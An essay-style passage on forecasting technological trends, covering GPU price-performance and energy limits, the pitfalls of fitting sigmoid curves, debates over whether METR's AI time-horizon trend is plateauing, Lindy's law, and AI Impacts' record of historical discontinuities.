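Del Sozzo and colleagues object to separating Tensor Cores from ordinary cores. They argue that the two compete for space on the chip, so an analysis that leaves out Tensor Cores misses what designers gained by giving up ordinary cores for them. They combine the two and find that 16-bit performance grew 62% a year, compared with Rahman's 36%, though they also studied a narrower set of chips. They are right to combine them when describing the past, because a buyer in 2025 could use the Tensor Cores. But the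 separation is more useful for forecasting, since extending the 62% trend assumes further innovations as large as the Tensor Core. Del Sozzo and colleagues accept this reasoning for number formats, and call it implausible that the formats can keep getting shorter.

Putting several pieces of silicon in one package is harder to classify. It gets around the limit of roughly 800 mm² that manufacturing equipment sets for a single piece. Using smaller pieces also reduces waste, because each is less likely to contain a defect. Beyond that saving, though, doubling the silicon in a package about doubles its cost, so performance per chip increases much more than performance per dollar.

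### Energy and Landauer's limit

The number of computations a computer performs per unit of energy doubled about every 1.6 years from the 1940s until around 2000, a trend known as Koomey's law. The doubling time then lengthened to about 2.6 years as voltages stopped falling.

The energy efficiency of NVIDIA's top GPUs at 16-bit precision doubled about every three years between its first Tensor Core chip in 2017 and the B200 in 2024. Performance rose about 20-fold over that period, while power rose about fourfold, from 300 W to 1,200 W in the most powerful version of the B200. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the 16-bit performance per watt of the best GPUs doubled every 1.57 years between 2007 and 2025, which seems to match the old rate but includes the one-off gains.

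Physics sets a minimum for the energy of ordinary computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit must release heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards it has one known value, so the memory's entropy, a measure of disorder, has fallen by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much, which they do by absorbing heat. At room temperature (300 K), the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

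The B300 uses 1,100 W and can perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which works out to 4.9 × 10^-13 joules per operation. That is 170 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing a single bit. However, each operation passes through many logic gates and erases many bits. If it erases about a thousand, the remaining gap is a factor of 170,000, or about 17 doublings of energy efficiency.

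A working chip would have to stop well short of that. Thermal noise flips a switch with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy holding the switch in place. A chip with 208 billion transistors running at 2 GHz has about 10^28 chances a year for such an error. To keep the expected number of errors per year below one, E has to be about 65 kT, or 93 times Landauer's minimum. This leaves about 11 doublings, which would take 17 years at the GPUs' recent rate and more than 30 at one doubling every three years.

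These figures are rough, but they show that Landauer's limit didn't cause any of the breaks so far. Leakage stopped the fall in voltage while chips were still using far more energy than the limit requires. Another practical obstacle could stop efficiency from improving decades before the limit becomes relevant. The limit also applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle use less energy than the limit, though nobody has built a practical one.

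### What a dollar buys

Price-performance combines all these trends, and in 2017 its growth appeared to have slowed sharply. Grace (2017) found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years (a doubling time of 1.2 years), but that on newer measures the same drop was taking about twelve years (a doubling time of 3.6 years). She warned that the data were messy and called the result tentative.

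Later data showed a milder slowdown. Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for GPUs that researchers used in machine learning, but with only 26 models the difference wasn't statistically significant. For the GPUs with the best price-performance each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years. Epoch AI considered about 2.5 years the most reliable estimate.

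Del Sozzo and colleagues' results imply that 16-bit operations per dollar on data-centre GPUs double every 2.0 years, and 32-bit operations per dollar every 2.5 years. They couldn't find reliable prices for about a third of the GPUs, because large buyers negotiate privately.

Epoch AI's newest estimate avoids part of that problem by weighting each chip by how much customers spent on it. Between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave this figure in November 2026.

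Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024. Then most of the spending shifted to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, and the rate rose to roughly a doubling each year. Anyone judging the trend from the first 18 months would have seen a plateau.

Epoch AI adjusts for shorter numbers by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, so moving from 16 to 8 bits doesn't normally count as progress. This adjustment only partly offsets the B300's gain from using 4-bit numbers, because the chip runs 4-bit operations about three times as fast as 8-bit ones, instead of twice. If Epoch AI rates each chip by its best format, removing this extra gain would lower the average for the last quarter of 2025 by about a fifth, but most of the growth would remain.

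The GB300 offers about 37 times as much adjusted performance per dollar as the older P100. A dollar buys 2.5 times as many transistors, and each transistor contributes about 15 times as much computation. Most of the improvement therefore came from better use of transistors, especially in Tensor Cores, and relatively little came from cheaper transistors.

Price-performance has kept improving even though clock speed has plateaued and progress in voltage, density and transistor cost has slowed. The improvement came from repeatedly replacing one source of gains with another, and it applies only to work that can run in parallel using numbers with few bits. Memory per dollar has not kept up, so progress has been much slower for programs limited by memory.

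If designers ran out of better ways to use transistors, and the price per transistor kept falling at 10% a year, price-performance would double only about every seven years. That is a pessimistic case, because NVIDIA's margins leave room for prices to fall, though cutting margins is another gain that can happen only once. Google's TPU v6e already offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's GB300, based on Epoch AI's use of what Google pays to have the TPU made as its price.

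## Can data reveal a plateau before it arrives?

Anyone who judged AI chips by their price-performance from 2023 to mid-2024 could have mistaken a plateau that was about to end for a lasting one. It is just as easy to miss a coming plateau, because growth can look healthy until shortly before it stops. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that measurements from the growth phase rarely reveal when a plateau will come because they contain a lot of information about how fast a quantity is growing but very little about its ceiling.

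### Growth with a brake

Sandberg and colleagues write growth as

y′ = k · H(y) · y

where y is the quantity, y′ is the speed at which it rises, and k is its initial growth rate. H is the damping term, which acts as a brake. It equals 1 when y is close to zero and falls to 0 when y reaches its ceiling, L. As long as H stays close to 1, y grows exponentially. The inflection point comes when H(y) · y is at its maximum.

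The best-known sigmoid is the logistic curve, for which H = 1 − y/L. Its brake tightens in proportion to y, so a quantity at 10% of its ceiling grows 10% more slowly than it did at the start. If the doubling time was originally T, the inflection point is still T × log2(L/y − 1) away:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Time left until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
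| 1% | 99% | 6.6 doubling times |
| 5% | 95% | 4.2 doubling times |
| 10% | 90% | 3.2 doubling times |
| 20% | 80% | 2 doubling times |
| 33% | 67% | 1 doubling time |
| 50% | 50% | None |

Suppose AI time horizons follow a logistic curve whose early doubling time was 130.8 days, METR's post-2023 estimate, and now stand at 10% of their ceiling. The doubling time would have lengthened to only about 145 days, even though the inflection point would be less than 14 months away. METR's estimate for the whole record since 2019 is 196.5 days, so the choice of which models to include affects the estimated doubling time far more than this slowdown would.

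Some brakes give no warning at all. Sandberg and colleagues' example is

H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

which means the smaller of the two numbers. Below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so H is exactly 1 and growth is purely exponential. The brake first acts at L/2. If y has grown to 10 so far, every ceiling above 20 produces exactly the same history, whether the ceiling is 25 or 25 million. Even an infinite number of perfect measurements could not tell these cases apart. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable.

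Real limits can behave much like a function with a sharp corner. The speed of sound hardly affected propellers until their tips came close to it, so the airspeed records from 1906 to 1923 contain no sign of the limit. Early sales of a new product can also give no sign of a limit, because the first buyers may differ from the majority who come later. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each spreading through a group with 10% of the population and another with 90%. The epidemics differed in immunity and incubation times, but their case numbers matched for 18 days before diverging widely.

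If a forecaster assumes that the curve is logistic, three exact measurements are enough to calculate all of it, including the plateau. The precision comes from the assumption, and Sandberg and colleagues call it "spurious certainty".

### A test with a known answer

They also tested the easier case, in which the forecaster is right to assume a logistic curve. The true curve had a growth rate of 1, a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. The forecaster saw five measurements, at times −5 to −1, with random errors whose standard deviation was 0.05. The forecaster started by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, allowed similarly broad ranges for the growth rate and the inflection point, and then used Bayes' rule to update on the measurements.

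Over 500 repeats, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that knowing the underlying process improves the forecast.

Including the growth rate brought the average estimate closer to the true value but did little to improve a single forecast. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.14 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it. If those figures describe the spread across the 500 repeats, the typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 0.18 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it.

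The test was also easier than it looks, because a forecaster who ignored the data and guessed 1, the middle of the range from 0 to 2, would have been exactly right. The data were poor, since the first three points on the true curve are 0.007, 0.018 and 0.047, all smaller than the typical measurement error.

### Why the bend always seems to be now

Software that fits a sigmoid outputs a ceiling even when the data do not determine one, and it tends to place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. In another of Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemics, the estimated inflection date kept moving later as time passed, until the real inflection occurred. A logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling, so placing the inflection point at the present means guessing that the ceiling is twice the present level.

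That guess is reasonable without other information, but Sandberg and colleagues regularly found far higher ceilings. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think the brake on growth acts strongly from the beginning.

Oil is the longest-running example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American output peaked in 1970, though it passed that level in 2018 after fracking opened new deposits. Later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent world peak, but world production kept rising. They had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a limit, since oil is finite.

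COVID-19 forecasts failed faster. Logistic curves had fitted the Chinese outbreaks well in retrospect. A paper published in July 2020 then predicted that infections would peak that October and total 14.12 million worldwide. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times as many cases. Astral Codex Ten also cites the United Nations' birth-rate projections for countries where births are declining. Each new projection showed the decline levelling off soon, but the real rates kept falling.

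The people who collected these examples were looking only for failed plateau forecasts, so the examples don't show that such forecasts fail more often than forecasts of continued growth. The chip industry's projection of 53 GHz processors and Kurzweil's projection for brain scanners erred at least as much by predicting too much growth. In each of the failed plateau forecasts, the forecaster inferred the date of the slowdown from the shape of the curve.

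### What helps

Sandberg and colleagues' first suggestion is to avoid forecasting with fitted sigmoids altogether. For people who must decide anyway, they recommend learning as much as possible about the process behind the data.

Knowing the ceiling helps most in forecasting a plateau. An epidemic, for example, is limited by the size of the population. In the simplest model, people mix at random and the epidemic stops growing once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of them has been infected, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R₀ is 3, that share is two-thirds. But R₀ is hard to estimate early in an epidemic, when a forecast would be most useful.

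By one rule of thumb, a sigmoid forecast becomes reliable once the quantity passes a third of its ceiling. On a logistic curve, that happens only one doubling time before the inflection point. The forecaster also has to know the ceiling from an independent source, and the COVID-19 paper that proposed the rule greatly underestimated the ceilings.

If growth slows in the same way as it accelerated, the second half of the curve can be worked out from the first, but only once the inflection point has passed. Theodore Modis, a specialist in S-curves, suggests fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the fit with the highest ceiling, because fits tend to underestimate the ceiling.

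Engineers can sometimes calculate a ceiling without using the trend. Marblestone and colleagues based their heat budget for a mouse brain on blood flow and the energy of laser pulses, so it would have been the same whether neuron counts were doubling every two years or every seven. No comparable calculation exists for AI capabilities, so anyone trying to tell whether progress is levelling off has mostly had to rely on the trend.

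### A sigmoid for AI

Ge and colleagues made the best-known attempt in February 2026. They fitted a single sigmoid to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, from July, reached 1 hour 50 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A logistic curve with its inflection point between these two values would level off at only about 3.4 hours.

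Ge and colleagues wrote that the data alone could not rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and that they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Their abstract made a stronger claim, that "the data does not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons". *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, kept that claim.

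Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had also considered a sigmoid in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons. According to Ge and colleagues, Kwa and West's team put the inflection point far in the future. The two teams had fitted the same kind of curve to much the same models and got opposite answers, as Sandberg and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect.

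METR rejects the logistic curve for two reasons. First, when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is correct, and it counts against every sigmoid forecast from such data. The second reason, that growth shows no sign of slowing, is weaker. When a logistic curve is at 5% of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate has fallen by only 5% from its initial value, so METR's data can rule out a nearby ceiling but not a distant one.

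### Minutes or logarithms

Ge and colleagues' inflection point came so early partly because of how they measured error. They fitted their sigmoid by minimising the squared error in the time horizon itself, while METR minimises the squared error in its logarithm.

If a curve gives twice the correct value for both GPT-4 (4 minutes) and GPT-5 (137 minutes), its errors are 4 and 137 minutes. After squaring, GPT-5's error counts nearly 1,200 times as much as GPT-4's, while on a log scale the two count equally. The early models therefore had almost no influence on the sigmoid, and the fit depended on the eight models released from September 2024 onwards.

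Ge and colleagues describe those eight models as lying on the straight middle part of the sigmoid. A logistic curve is straightest at its inflection point, so a fit dominated by these models was likely to have its inflection point among them.

On their measure, the sigmoid fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18, if their figures are in minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since METR did not fit its curve to minimise that kind of error. They also tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it, which favours curves with more parameters.

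Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a time horizon grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. A 15-minute error would be enormous for GPT-4 but trivial for a model with a 12-hour horizon. However, a log fit gives GPT-2 as much weight as the latest model, so it is slow to show a real slowdown. The two regressions on neuron counts involved the same trade-off.

Others saw acceleration in the same months. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. A contributor to the online discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* thought it plausible that the trend could reach infinity at a finite date, but warned that it was quite noisy.

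### Two technologies multiplied together

Ge and colleagues' second model has a better foundation, because it includes a cause. It separates the ability of the base model, which comes mainly from size and training data, from the improvement that comes with training it to reason step by step:

time horizon = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, which is zero for models that don't reason. Both follow sigmoids over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Because the two abilities multiply, a rapid rise in reasoning can keep the total growing after base ability has levelled off.

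The fit put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, four months after the paper came out. The model's forecast was close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattened, barring another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

This forecast is more useful than the single sigmoid because it explains why growth would stop and what could restart it. But the data can barely separate its two parts, base ability and reasoning. Nearly every leading model since late 2024 has been trained to reason, so METR's measurements show the product of the two abilities, not how much each contributes. The same time horizons could result if base ability kept improving and reasoning contributed less than Ge and colleagues estimated.

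Their mathematical argument also has an implication that fits METR's data poorly. They prove that a product of several equally steep sigmoids, with evenly spaced inflection points, keeps growing until the last inflection point and then levels off. But its growth rate falls each time one of the sigmoids flattens. On a log plot, this product would bend downwards well before the final plateau, whereas METR's line became steeper after 2023. The fitted model avoids this because it lets reasoning rise faster than base ability did. Growth can continue at or above the old rate only if the new technology improves quickly enough to make up for the old one's slowdown.

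### What METR measured next

There was already evidence against the single sigmoid when the paper appeared. METR had published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 about seven weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025, but Ge and colleagues' data did not include it. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the model's time horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes, well above the implied ceiling of 3.4 hours.

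Later estimates exceeded it by much more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes METR's November update, in which GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

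| Model | METR published its estimate | Time horizon | Multiple of the sigmoid's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 40 hours | 12 |

The sigmoid's ceiling is too low even after allowing for measurement error, because the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than one and a half times that ceiling.

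The two-part model also underestimated progress, even before its predicted slowdown was due to begin. In METR's original trend, the time horizon doubled every seven months. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that trend would have reached about 4 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and less than 7 hours by July. The seven-month exponential was itself too low, so a model that stayed close to it and then flattened was bound to be too low as well. According to Faisal, the doubling time in METR's latest results is about 3.6 months.

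### How good are the measurements?

METR's estimates for long tasks are much less certain than those for short ones. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other 26 times are estimates. Cotra, who now works at METR, writes that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the best models were close to solving the whole collection.

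These problems affect the level of the trend more than its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. On a log plot, multiplying all the horizons by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

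*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* identifies a different distortion. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was in the easy range, and the leading models since o3 have been beyond it, so a log plot of time horizons, if anything, understates recent progress compared with that of 2023 and 2024.

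METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The results were much worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

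There is a similar gap in practical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that growth at OpenAI between June and October 2026 was much slower than METR's trend implied.

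That is a good reason not to treat a 40-hour time horizon as the ability to do any week-long job, but it is weaker evidence of a plateau, because four months at one company is a very short record. According to the OpenAI report that Naam draws on, the company's agents also completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

### Does an inflection point depend on the units?

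Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, offers a check that doesn't use human task times. If AI capabilities had passed their inflection point in mid-2025, the index should have risen more slowly afterwards.

Instead, it seems to have risen faster. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026; summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders will find this hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions.

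A high score doesn't guarantee competence at a real job either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that top the index, on Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the deeper problem that AI capability has no proper unit. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but one point on an index, or one extra hour of time horizon, may not always represent the same gain in ability. METR's trend is exponential when measured in hours and a straight line when measured in the logarithm of hours, and it would be a sigmoid if measured as a percentage of tasks solved. All three measures rank the models in the same order, but whether progress appears to be accelerating depends on the measure.

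The claim that AI capabilities in general have passed an inflection point is therefore not well defined, but it becomes well defined if limited to time horizons on METR's tasks, and the evidence so far suggests that these have not passed one. Neuron counts and operations per dollar don't have this problem because their units have a fixed meaning.

### The record of AI forecasts

Even people who extrapolate the trend can be too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had accelerated, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, and METR's November result is close to the top of her range.

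Other forecasts overestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by that August. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In the discussion that tdo started, one commenter noted that progress was also behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress keeps accelerating. In the scenario, the best models score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, by the end of the month. The best real models were at about 75%.

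By November 2026, whether *AI 2027* looked too fast or too slow depended on the measure. Mowshowitz reads METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds the scenario far too fast because its time horizons are more than 100 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. A few forecasts can't show whether people usually expect too much or too little from AI, and the same forecast can look too bold one year and too cautious the next.

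### Lindy's law

The blogger Scott Alexander, replying to Ge and colleagues in an essay on Astral Codex Ten, argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should either model what drives AI progress or fall back on a default. His proposed default is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process we know nothing about will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019 and calculates a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

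The formula behind this number is

chance of ending within r years = r / (a + r)

where a is the trend's present age. With a = 7 and r = 2, it gives 2/9, or 22%. The formula assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, so that the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. The trend will end within two years only if its total life is less than nine years, which means that more than 7/9 of it is already over. The chance of this is 2/9.

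The formula gives an even chance that the trend will last at least another seven years. Alexander writes that a process continues "on average" for as long as it already has, but under this formula that is true only if "average" means the median. The mean is infinite because the formula gives a substantial chance of extremely long durations.

He also assumes that the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution, with many short lives and a few very long ones, and admits he doesn't know what that means for AI. A different Pareto distribution gives a mean of seven more years and a 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, chance of an end within two years. Both are reasonable readings of Lindy's law, so the 22% is only a rough estimate.

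The starting date matters just as much. Here are the chances of a break within two years of May 2026, when Alexander wrote:

| The trend begins with | Age in May 2026 | Chance of a break within two years |
|---|---|---|
| The era of scaling up AI models, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.2 years | 39% |
| The first reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 55% |

The formula can't tell us which of these is the right trend.

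The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people start graphing a trend when it has become impressive and argue about its end when they suspect the end is near. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist, proposed a similar rule in 1993 for estimating how much longer something will survive. Sandberg and colleagues think the rule can help date an inflection point if the starting date is known, but they advise caution and cite published criticism of it. They add that it shouldn't be used to estimate how far a sigmoid has risen towards its ceiling, because the curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, and a random moment is least likely to fall when it is halfway up.

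Other critics argue that a trend is evidence about the future only if somebody can explain what produces it and why that cause will persist. For example, if a company's revenue kept growing tenfold every year, it would soon exceed the whole world economy, but nobody expects that growth to continue.

Processor clock speeds show that Lindy's law can forecast badly when the cause of a plateau is known. By 2002, clock speeds had been rising for about 30 years, so Lindy's law gave only a 6% chance that the trend would break within two years. It broke in 2004. An engineer who knew how much heat the fastest processors produced had good reason to put the chance far higher.

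Alexander would largely agree, since he recommends understanding the process wherever possible and using Lindy's law only in cases of real ignorance. AI is somewhere in between, because forecasters know a good deal about the supply of chips and data centres, but much less about why larger models perform better or how long researchers will keep finding new training methods. The causal objection also matters less for short forecasts. Extending METR's trend by one or two doublings has worked well so far without any agreed explanation. The median forecast from Lindy's law would extend it by seven years, or more than 19 doublings at the recent rate, but the law gives no reason to think that whatever drives the trend could last that long.

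Alexander applies his formula to the time before a trend "changes shape", which can mean speeding up as well as reaching a plateau. The last clear break in METR's record was an acceleration, when the doubling time shortened after 2023. The 22% covers both a slowdown and a further acceleration, so the chance of a plateau within two years is lower.

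## How often does a technology jump ahead of its trend?

A forecaster who allows only for slowdowns will miss the times when a trend speeds up. The most abrupt speedups are discontinuities, sudden advances measured by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. The main collection of cases is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that wanted to know whether AI might advance this way. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives.

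### Converting a jump into years

AI Impacts researchers started with about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the suggestions came from sources including questions on Facebook and Quora, a reward for good examples, and image searches for graphs with sudden jumps. They then looked for a measurable quantity connected with each suggestion, and set many suggestions aside because they found no data.

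For each new record, they decided what the trend had been until then. They treated it as a straight line or an exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and took the growth rate from the first and last points of the period they had chosen. If two advances in a row came much faster than expected, they started a new trend from the next point. The size of a discontinuity is then

years ahead = (gain since the last record / earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

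AI Impacts counts an advance as a discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as a large one if it equals at least a hundred. For an exponential trend, progress is measured in logarithms. A discontinuity is robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new record obviously departed from it.

Superconductors provide a good example. These materials carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The first, mercury, worked below 4.2 K in 1911. By 1986 the record was 35 K, an average gain of 0.41 K a year. In 1987 researchers found that YBCO, a ceramic of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, superconducted at 93 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the discontinuity at 140 years:

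(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140

This assumes a straight-line trend. An exponential through the same two points, 1911 and 1986, doubles every 24.5 years, which would put YBCO only about 34 years ahead. A line was a reasonable choice because the temperature had risen gradually, but the jump counts as a large discontinuity with a line and a moderate one with an exponential.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

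AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large, but judged only 20 to be robust. One event could cause several discontinuities, since a single invention can set records on more than one measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts 63 events. Ten caused robust jumps of more than a century, and five caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. The other 48 departed from trends too unclear for anyone to be confident about.

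| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Egyptians began building on a colossal scale in stone |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | An engineer built a far larger ship |
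| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | A better cable replaced the first |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 | Germany built a giant gun |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft replaced ships |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 | A new theory allowed a thinner deck |
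| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | About 7,000 | Nuclear energy replaced chemical energy |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets replaced aircraft |
| YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | Researchers tried a new class of material |

Four of the ten jumps involve crossing the Atlantic, where a new technology had to get all the way across before it could affect the record. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane flew at about 48 km/h, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it could cover only a few hundred feet. Planes then improved faster than ships for 16 years without affecting the record, because none could fly the roughly 2,600 km across the ocean. The first plane that did was about four times as fast as the best liner.

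The missile had to be fast to cross the ocean. On a flat Earth without air, a projectile launched at 45° with speed v lands at a distance of v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 2,600 km requires a launch speed of 5 km/s, which gives a horizontal speed of about 13,000 km/h. The last aircraft on AI Impacts' list of jumps averaged 533 km/h in 1945. Grace points out that someone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted this discontinuity.

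Other jumps depended more on what somebody was willing to build. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a large ship was a good idea. It never filled its cargo holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 120 km away but could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but that nobody had thought it worth building.

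Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 it was 5 million times. Money contributed to this jump to nuclear weapons, since the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump mainly to physics, because atomic nuclei hold far more energy than chemical bonds.

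### The same event on another measure

AI Impacts found no sign that early nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, each additional bomb of the 1945 design cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the whole project's cost over the first nine bombs raises the figure to $111,000. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, though this comparison favors TNT because its price leaves out the other parts of a bomb.

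The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a big advance over ships only for short messages. It took about 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* used a 140-character message, a length the group calls somewhat arbitrary.

The assumed shape of the trend can matter as much as the measure. The Royal Navy's largest warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all ships, grew roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. Against a hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend instead of 400.

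### Why fast trends rarely produce a discontinuity

Measuring a jump in years makes any advance look large if the earlier trend was slow. By the formula for target dates, a jump is worth the number of doublings it contains times the earlier doubling time. Explosives improved about fourfold in the thousand years before nuclear weapons, so their doubling time was roughly 500 years. Here is how they compare with two faster trends:

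| Quantity | Doubling time | Value of a tenfold jump | Sudden gain needed for a ten-year discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive energy per kilogram, before 1945 | 500 years | 1,660 years | 1.4% |
| Operations per dollar, GPUs up to 2021 | 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 16-fold |
| AI time horizons since 2023 | 130.8 days | 1.2 years | 250 million-fold |

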